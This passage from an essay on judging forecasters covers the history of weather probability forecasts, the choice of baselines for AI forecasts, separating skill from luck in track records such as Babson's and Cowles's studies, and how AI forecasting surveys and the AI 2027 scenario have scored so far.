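Rain probabilities brought regular scoring to the whole United States. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) traces them to the Travelers Weather Service, a private company that began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. Government offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed within two years. In 1965 the Weather Bureau planned a wider test. In its memo *Precipitation-Probability Forecast Program* (National Weather Service), it told selected offices to make probability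 forecasts for six months without publishing them. The bureau would then use the results to decide whether to continue the forecasts and issue them to the public.

The public system started in spring 1966, according to *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). The bureau also used climatology to set the probability at which forecasters should mention rain in words. It chose 30%, just above rain's usual frequency of 20 to 25% in the eastern states.

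A national record of forecasts and outcomes began in April of that year, so officials could follow the programme's skill almost from the start. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, the same Murphy who later wrote about Finley, used such records and their own experiments to study calibration. Their review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, describes meteorology as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that have been evaluated in detail.

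In an experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, fourteen government forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts for twelve-hour periods. They gave the chance of measurable rain or snow at a typical point in the metropolitan area, which they forecast every day at work, and at five particular rain gauges. These forecasts were "quite reliable", meaning well calibrated. The forecasters also gave the chance of rain or snow at one or more of twenty gauges across the area, and their average probability was much too low. They had years of practice with point forecasts but little with area forecasts, so calibration on one kind of question may not carry over even to a closely related one.

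They may also have been unsure what the second question meant. In a survey of nearly 700 government forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, which is the chance of rain at a given point. Another 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

The National Weather Service (1986) measured the skill of forecasts for about 80 places by comparing them with the climatology of each place and month. It used this measure of skill because the Brier score changes with how often it rains, which varies from year to year. Over twenty years, skill in forecasting rain rose by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year or more for each of three forecast periods between 12 and 48 hours ahead. Temperature errors also shrank, but temperature forecasts for 48 to 60 hours ahead mostly showed no clear improvement, though that record began only in 1975.

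Local forecasters could see guidance that a central office produced, increasingly by computer. For rain in the next 12 to 24 hours, the guidance was at first much less skillful than the local forecasts, but it improved faster. The local forecasters usually remained more skillful, though by much less at longer lead times.

### Which came first, skill or authority

Weather forecasters had public authority long before anyone regularly measured their skill. The United States had issued national forecasts for thirteen years before Finley's critics began arguing about how to score them, and the argument had little effect on his public standing. In October 1885, more than a year after the letter about the ignoramus, the St. Paul Daily Globe's *Predicting Tornadoes* told readers that the "percentage of verification is already gratifying".

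The Army ended Finley's tornado forecasts in 1887, apparently for reasons unrelated to his scores. Officials believed the forecasts would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. According to another National Weather Service history, officials also worried about the limits of the observing network. Government forecasters could not use the word "tornado" until 1938.

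A single success brought tornado forecasting back. On 20 March 1948 a tornado wrecked aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, and the commanding general told the base's forecasters never to let that happen again without a forecast. Five days later two of them, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, saw a similar weather pattern. They forecast a tornado under orders, and one crossed the base that evening. The Storm Prediction Center, the government office that now forecasts tornadoes for the public, calls the second tornado's arrival "fortuitous". Fawbush and Miller were soon forecasting tornadoes for the Air Force over much of the central United States.

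A forecast for one base on one evening is much less likely to come true by chance than one for a whole district, so this success was stronger evidence than any one of Finley's 28 hits, though it was still only one forecast. Pressure from the press and the public helped persuade the Weather Bureau to start its own tornado unit in 1952, and the unit's first public forecast was for the wrong area.

The government tested rain probabilities for six months before releasing them to the public, but by then it had been forecasting the weather for 95 years. It could run the trial because nobody's livelihood depended on the result. Most AI forecasters have no government office backing them, so they have more to gain from good scores and more reason to choose a baseline that is easy to beat.

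### Baselines for AI forecasts

In an invented example, the best AI model scored 60% on a benchmark a year ago and scores 80% today. A forecaster predicts that the best score in a year's time will be 86%, and it turns out to be 90%, so the forecast was off by 4 points. The forecaster's skill depends on the baseline, because skill here is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's error.

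| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 10 points | 0.60 |
| The trend continues, in percentage points | 100% | 10 points | 0.60 |
| The trend continues, in log-odds | 91.4% | 1.4 points | −1.8 |
| The expert median | 83% | 7 points | 0.43 |

"No change" is the AI version of persistence, but it is usually a much weaker baseline for AI than for the weather. Tomorrow may be warmer or colder than today, whereas the best score on record can only stay the same or rise. When new models appear every few months, a forecast of a modest rise over a year will usually beat "no change". "No change" is harder to beat over a week, or on a benchmark where models already score close to 100%.

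On yes-or-no questions, the same baseline can look better than it is. The forecast "Human-level AI will not arrive this year" has been right every year so far, just as the forecast "no tornado" was right on nearly every day.

"The trend continues" takes account of steady progress, so it is a fairer baseline for most benchmark forecasts, but it depends on how the trend is drawn. In the example, extending the line in percentage points gives 100%, while extending it in log-odds gives 91.4%. The starting year matters too. If progress has recently sped up, a line fitted to many years will lag behind, and anyone who has noticed the change can beat it. A line fitted only to the latest few months may run too far ahead. A change in the test can also produce a false jump, as Costa found when he compared the two versions of METR's time-horizon measure. The forecaster should therefore publish the baseline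 with the forecast, naming the data, the starting date, the scale and the version of the test. Otherwise, once the result is known, they can pick whichever trend did worst, much as Hazen chose his weights after seeing Finley's results.

The median expert forecast can serve as a baseline because copying it takes no expertise. Forecasters who merely repeat it may have good Brier scores, but their skill against it will be zero. The median becomes too easy to beat when the experts are slow to react. On the OSWorld test it turned out 12.6 points too low, so a forecaster could miss by 10 points and still show skill. It also goes out of date quickly. A new model almost reached the Forecasting Research Institute's median for task length before the survey closed, and anyone who answered a week later had the advantage of knowing about that model. A fair comparison therefore uses forecasts made on the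 same day.

A forecaster who followed Jolliffe and Stephenson's rule would report all three comparisons and claim skill only if their forecasts beat the best baseline over the whole set. This is a strict test when the set is small, because one of the baselines may do well by luck.

Timeline forecasts are harder, because no baseline can be checked against an event that has not happened. "The trend continues" gives a date for AGI only after someone decides what level on the trend counts as AGI, and a forecaster can make the baseline implausible by choosing an absurdly high or low level. "No change" could mean that last year's median date still stands. That baseline can be scored within a year, but it tests skill at predicting opinion rather than AI. If the median moves earlier every year, the baseline becomes easy to beat by guessing that the median will move earlier again. Such steady movement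 also suggests that the forecasters have been slow to use what they know, because a well-informed date should be about as likely to move later as earlier.

Some timeline forecasts can be broken into yearly questions, such as "Will AGI arrive in 2027, if it has not arrived before?" If one forecaster says 10% every year and another says 1%, each year without AGI adds 0.01 to the first forecaster's total of squared gaps and 0.0001 to the second's. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, the first adds 0.81 and finishes with 0.90, while the second adds 0.98 and finishes with 0.98. The first forecaster finishes with the better, lower total, but anyone comparing their scores during the first nine years would have trusted the second.

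## Telling skill from luck in a track record

Roger Babson, one of the founders of commercial business forecasting, told his annual business conference on 5 September 1929 that a stock market crash was coming "sooner or later" and that it might be "terrific". Walter Friedman recounts in *Financial History* (2026) that prices fell at once, in what journalists called the "Babson Break", but soon recovered. By the middle of the month some share indices were setting records and the forecast looked foolish, according to a passage from Liaquat Ahamed's *Lords of Finance* that Value Investing World (2012) reprinted. The October crash, seven weeks after the warning, made Babson a celebrity, although his forecast had not changed.

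### Scoring a repeated warning

In his September speech, Babson said he was repeating his warning of the previous two years, that a crash would take 60 to 80 points off the Dow Jones average. The economist Irving Fisher quotes the speech in *The Stock Market Crash* (1930). Fisher, who like the Harvard Economic Service had failed to foresee the crash, had reason to belittle a rival, but anyone can check the figures in his footnote. The Dow stood at 194 when Babson first gave the warning in 1927, so a fall of 60 points would have taken it to 134. Its lowest point in the 1929 crash was 199, so anyone who sold in 1927 on Babson's advice got a lower price than they would have got at the bottom of the crash.

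The warning had no deadline, so anyone judging it has to choose one and apply it to every year. With a deadline of twelve months, the warnings of 1927 and 1928 were false alarms and the warning of 1929 was a hit. Even the 1929 warning understated the fall, as the Dow dropped about 180 points from its peak of 381 (Time, 2014), more than twice what Babson had forecast. Because he forecast the fall in points, the warning also became easier to fulfil as the market rose. A 60-point fall was 31% of the Dow in 1927 but only 16% at the peak. The Dow did fall far below 134 by 1932, but Babson had changed his mind by then. He had declared that 1931 "should offer the greatest opportunities of any year for a generation", and shares lost more than half their value that year.

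If Babson had said each September that there was about a 30% chance of a crash within a year, one hit in three years would have been a good result, and investors could have moved part of their money out of shares. His "sooner or later" gave them no such guidance. If there is a 10% chance of a crash in any year, someone who predicts one every year, without knowing which years are more dangerous, has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten years. People who look only at the year of the crash will think this forecaster has a perfect record.

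Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can reward those who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2. They compared a forecaster who used all the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts. The extremist's average squared error was ten times as large over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller over the highest 5% (1.61 against 2.12). According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), some recent studies still make this mistake by testing AI weather models only on occasions when extreme weather occurred.

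A judge should group a forecaster's predictions by the probability stated, regardless of what happened afterwards. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of a financial crisis at 10%. The judge should take every year with that forecast and check whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them.

### Comparing forecasters with chance

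Alfred Cowles hoped to find market forecasters with real ability and learn which of their methods worked. His 1932 lecture, published as *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), covered 45 agencies, some of which both picked individual shares and forecast the whole market. Sixteen financial services had made about 7,500 share recommendations, and their picks did 1.43% a year worse than the average share, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*.

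Cowles compared 24 publications' forecasts of the whole market, made from January 1928 to June 1932, with random choices. The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, quotes the results. As a group, the publications did 4% a year worse than the average of all the random performances. A poor average could still hide a few good forecasters, so Cowles also made 24 imaginary records by choosing actions at random. The best imaginary record matched the best real one, and the worst real forecasters lost more than the worst imaginary ones. In 1931, when the market fell 54%, the publications made sixteen optimistic forecasts for every three pessimistic ones.

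Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of these forecasters for longer, seven of them until July 1943. Because the forecasts were often ambiguous, two people separately graded how optimistic each one was. Cowles then imagined an investor who put everything into shares after a fully optimistic forecast, half after a doubtful one and nothing after a fully pessimistic one. His baseline was an investor who always kept half their money in shares, which gives the average result of all possible forecasts.

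The 11 forecasters beat this baseline by an average of only 0.2% a year. Their results ranged from 6.02% above it to 5.62% below it, much as one would expect from luck alone. Of their 6,904 forecasts, more than four times as many were optimistic as pessimistic, although share prices fell by a third over the period.

To find out whether the best forecasting agency had merely been lucky, Cowles traced its published record back to 1903. Over the 40 years its forecasts would have returned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% for holding the shares in the Dow. The agency followed the market's current direction until it seemed to have turned. Cowles found that this might work because share prices had continued in the previous month's direction 748 times from 1836 to 1935 and reversed 450 times.

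The longer record is better evidence than the 15 years that first drew Cowles's attention, even though it includes them. But the agency never defined its method precisely enough for two people to apply it and get the same answer. Cowles also warned readers that he had chosen the one-month interval with hindsight, after trying many others.

Alfred Cowles's verdict on William Peter Hamilton depended on the choice of baseline. Hamilton, a Wall Street Journal editor, had forecast the market in his columns for decades, and Cowles's test seemed to show that he had no skill. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) re-examined the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* explains that Cowles had compared returns without adjusting for risk. A forecaster who keeps clients out of the market part of the time exposes them to less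 risk, so a slightly lower return may still reflect skill.

Cowles discounted his best forecaster's 6.02% because he had picked the best of 11. The same correction applies whenever people notice a forecaster because of a success. Suppose 45 forecasters, as many as Cowles had agencies, each make five yes-or-no calls by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so the chance that every one of them makes a mistake is:

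(31/32)⁴⁵ = 0.24

If 45 people each guess on five calls with 50-50 odds, there is a 76% chance that at least one has a perfect record. If each makes ten calls, the chance falls to about 4%. But if 10,000 people make ten calls each, about ten of them will be right every time, and a reader who comes across one of the ten on social media will not see the other 9,990. Fisher's book names three observers besides Babson who had noticed signs that the market was near its 1929 peak, but only Babson became a celebrity.

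### Why a bold success can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a famous success can even count against a forecaster. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economic forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Among the Journal's forecasters, the analyst who correctly called the most extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record, missing interest rates and inflation by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

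In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) described Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data. Sohn had expected high inflation when most others expected low inflation. He credited an intuition he had after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

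Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the information will seldom predict one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. In an invented example, inflation jumps in 5 of 100 quarters. A warning sign appears before 4 of the 5 jumps, but also before 16 of the 95 ordinary quarters. When the sign appears, the chance of a jump is 4 in 20, or 20%.

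| | Never predicts a jump | Predicts a jump whenever the sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps called correctly | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong calls in 100 quarters | 5 | 17 |

Both forecasters see the same sign, but the bold one will be famous after the first jump despite being wrong more than three times as often as the cautious one. A third forecaster, who said 20% when the sign appeared and about 1% otherwise, would have a better Brier score (0.04) than the cautious forecaster (0.05) or the bold one (0.17). Still, someone who would lose far more from a missed jump than from a false alarm might prefer the bold forecaster to the cautious one, as Nichols argued about tornado warnings.

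A critic on the finance site Daily Speculations objected that the Wall Street Journal data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Three years is a short time to observe rare events, so those data alone are weak evidence that bold forecasters do worse in general. Denrell limits the claim to fields where luck matters a lot. Luck plays little part in the Olympic 100 metres, so a surprising winner there is probably very fast.

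### How many calls are enough

Suppose a forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and a coin would get 50%. To detect the difference reliably, a judge needs enough questions to limit two errors. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the forecaster is really no different from a coin, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of questions is then:

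*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The square roots measure how much a single answer varies by chance, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. A forecaster who gets 70% right needs only about 47 questions, because 70% is twice as far from 50% as 60% is.

The formula assumes independent questions, meaning that getting one right says nothing about the next. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

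*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number of independent questions is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5. For someone who is right half the time, that correlation means that getting one question right raises the chance of getting another right from 50% to 60%. Adding questions barely helps, since even a thousand would provide less information than five independent ones. At the equivalent of 4.5 independent questions a year, reaching 194 would take about 43 years, even if each year were independent of the last.

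AI questions are correlated because their answers depend on the pace of progress. A better training method or a larger computing budget can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, lengthen the tasks that models complete and bring in more revenue. A forecaster who expected a fast year will therefore be right or wrong about most of these together. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten forecasts that its author made that January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too low. By summer, AI was proving so many theorems that the author also reconsidered a forecast that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though this case was less clear.

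Skill is easier to tell from luck in weather forecasting. Rain in Hartford today has little to do with rain there next month, so a few years of daily forecasts provide hundreds of nearly independent cases. AI forecasters can make their cases more independent by spreading their questions over several years and including topics that depend less on the pace of AI progress, such as court rulings and legislation.

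### Judging a forecaster with one famous success

These steps put the corrections into practice:

1. Collect everything the forecaster predicted on the subject, repeats included. If a prediction has no deadline, choose one before looking at the outcome.
2. Find out whether people noticed the forecaster before or after the success. If after, ask how many others were making forecasts at the time.
3. Compare each prediction with a baseline that was available on the day the forecaster made it.
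4. Group the predictions that would succeed or fail together, and count the groups.
5. Set the famous success aside and see how good the rest of the record is.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a good test case. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted rapid AI progress, enormous spending on computing and a government takeover of the leading AI companies. Goldman's (2025) *Fortune* profile describes the $1.5 billion hedge fund he built on the essay. Two scorecards assess his claims. For *How did Leo do?* (2026), a forum user had Anthropic's Claude check the main ones in March 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) covers the evidence up to May. The table combines some of their findings.

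| Claim in June 2024 | Evidence by spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will improve by working longer on each answer | OpenAI released such a model within months |
| Models will soon master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | The top score rose from 60% to 94% |
| Electric power will limit American data centres more than chips will | Buyers waited up to six years for large gas turbines |
| AI revenue will reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 | $60 billion at most in March |
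| The US government will bring the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028 | No merger of labs, and no trillions from Congress |
| The United States will tighten controls on chip exports | It loosened them |
| AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Undecided |

Aschenbrenner was well known before the results came in, so selection is less of a problem with him than with Babson. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab held a seminar on his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) less than four months after he published it.

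Aschenbrenner made his forecasts about computing by extending trends, so they show less skill than they seem to when the baseline is that the trend continues. He was still right to trust those trends when many experts expected slower progress. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with real foresight, but adds that several calls were only months ahead of the consensus and that a careful reader of industry research could have worked out most of them.

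The forum user graded the revenue claim in March, before its mid-2026 deadline. One reader objected that missing by less than a factor of two was not bad, and the forum user agreed that the rating was harsh and softened the wording. Stating in 2024 how large a miss was acceptable would have settled the matter.

The claims in the table mostly depend on two things. The predictions about technology and power would succeed together if companies kept investing heavily in AI and the models kept improving, and the political ones would fail together if Washington did not treat AI as a wartime project. The scorecard is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions would be. It amounts to perhaps one large success and one large failure so far, though the political deadlines have not all passed. The fund's profits add little evidence, because its main investments were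 bets on the same boom. A separate bet on a huge rise in interest rates had not paid off by May 2026.

Apart from the boom, Aschenbrenner's record consists mostly of political forecasts, so it gives a reader good reason to take him seriously on investment and computing but not on what governments will do. No one can check his calibration, because he tells what he calls the "modal story", the single course of events he thinks most likely, without attaching probabilities to it. His phrase for AGI by 2027, "strikingly plausible", is as vague as "a serious possibility" was in 1951. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, he can fairly say that he never called it certain, and readers will disagree about whether he was wrong. If it has arrived, he will deserve credit for a date that few experts shared in 2024, but that success will depend on the same rapid progress as his earlier hits.

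## How AI forecasters have scored so far

To show how well people in general forecast AI, many people have to answer the same questions about what will happen by a set date, before anyone knows the outcome; one person's correct predictions are not enough. Researchers have run several such exercises since 2021. By late 2026, enough questions had resolved to show who came closer on which subjects, and whether forecasters had expected too much or too little.

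### The early record

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and both resembled earlier predictions that had already failed.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores a year or more ahead. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. Their forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and slightly too high on a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

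AI researchers made the same mistake in a survey a year later. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades their 2016 and 2022 predictions for 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or folding laundry. The 2016 predictions looked accurate, with six milestones coming earlier than predicted, six later, and the essay in exactly the predicted year. Of the 2022 predictions, nine were too late and none too early. Some of those nine milestones had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the median researcher expected that in 2027.

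Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever distance in time sounded reasonable. The typical predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. People who forecast this way will look accurate whenever progress happens to match the distance they usually give, as it did after 2016. The 2016 survey's record has also worsened since. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and the 2022 median was 2037, but AI did it in 2026.

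### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, both superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held distinctive views about long-term dangers, including human extinction.

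By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned what AI models could do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

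| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply:

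2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally on AI should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts did no better overall partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the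 air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have had a specialist's optimism about their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

Neither group's individual members beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The forecasters did beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to beat "no change" weakly but not "the trend continues".

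The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Predictions for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 were much keener on AI. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI published the results.

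| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
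| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

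Four of the benchmarks use percentages, so their errors can be averaged. The median forecast missed by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 20 on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath, an average of 10.1. "No change" would have missed by 9.2, 47, 48.1 and 16.7, an average of about 30. The forecasters' skill is therefore:

1 − 10.1/30.25 = 0.67

The starting points in the table include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Scores from before o3 were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. If those are the starting points, "no change" misses by about 40 points on average, and the forecasters' skill rises to 0.75 for the same forecasts. Some respondents reasoned from the older scores, so neither skill figure is quite fair to everyone. "The trend continues" would be a harder baseline, and the XPT's participants failed to beat it.

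The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecasts were too low. Many thought AI companies would hesitate to report high scores because those would invite scrutiny. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Forecasters reasoned that companies train their models for that test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark.

The risk ratings show how little three questions can establish. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and the answer was yes each time, so the Brier score is:

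(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 = 0.2575

Answering 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.25, slightly better. But even if the forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% had been perfectly calibrated, their expected score would have been about 0.226, so chance could explain the result. The biggest miss was on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Many forecasters argued, probably correctly, that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by helping someone with basic training make a known threat.

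The most striking error was on revenue, where the median forecast was only about half the true figure. This was partly because the survey's starting point was an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

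Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%. That forecast was off by about 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2. People who follow AI closely had expected job losses and safety worries to alarm everyone else much sooner.

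### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*AI 2027* is a dated scenario, so probabilities and Brier scores do not suit it. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by pace instead. A pace of 50% means that a level the scenario reached in six months took twelve months in reality.

Their February 2026 figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace is an average over categories of prediction. The two authors averaged this way because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, and they did not want that subject to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They were grading themselves and chose the less flattering method, which counts in their favour.

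The scenario's accuracy varied a good deal by category. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was either on pace or a third behind, depending on whether one corrects a charting error in the original scenario.

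Some outside graders were more favorable and others harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and put the delay at about a month. The scenario had come out only in April, so being a month late after five months means events were moving at a little over 80% of the predicted pace.

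The newsletter Second Thoughts picked out the prediction that matters most to the plot, which is how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. The authors' grade for it was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when the scenario starts. By their reckoning, it had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base. They added that the grade was an educated guess because nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The newsletter corrected its post.

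In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. Some of the rise since their previous grading may come from dropping the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and those about computing power in late 2025. Their biggest error was again about the public. The survey they had chosen to measure attention to AI showed no increase, but they thought AI had plainly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. The scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

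In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, AI was already speeding up research progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This prediction had been the furthest behind in February and was now ahead. The reversal is partly due to a change in how they measured the speed-up, since the February grade relied on their own guess and the November grade on METR's figures, which are also uncertain.

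Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than its January forecasts implied. Those forecasts covered five subjects, each with an easier task given an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one given a 20% chance. By 13 August AI had done, or probably done, three of the five easier tasks, which were finishing a Pokémon game, writing a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. Of the harder tasks, it had clearly not organised a wedding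 or written an excellent text adventure, and only the mathematics paper was in doubt. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI should complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of December. By that measure they were doing well, although some came true sooner than the author expected.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has few scores so far because many of its questions fall due in 2030 or 2040. On one of these, the share of America's electricity that AI will use, the median expert forecast was 7% by 2030. The institute set up the survey to collect forecasts that can be scored from people who are already influential. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members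 of the public answer the same questions.

Early signs suggest that the experts expect too little progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their forecasts for the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. Late in 2025, the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five where earlier leaders had each solved one. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the median expert had expected it to take five years.

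Something similar happened in spring 2026, when a new model almost reached the experts' year-end forecast for METR's task time horizon before the survey closed. It passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and doubled the best result from the day the survey opened. The superforecasters had forecast a slightly longer horizon than the experts, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the XPT, the superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts.

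The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results included dates for AGI, but the institute could measure change over time only in AI's expected impact. In summer 2025 it asked its panel to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. It asked again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

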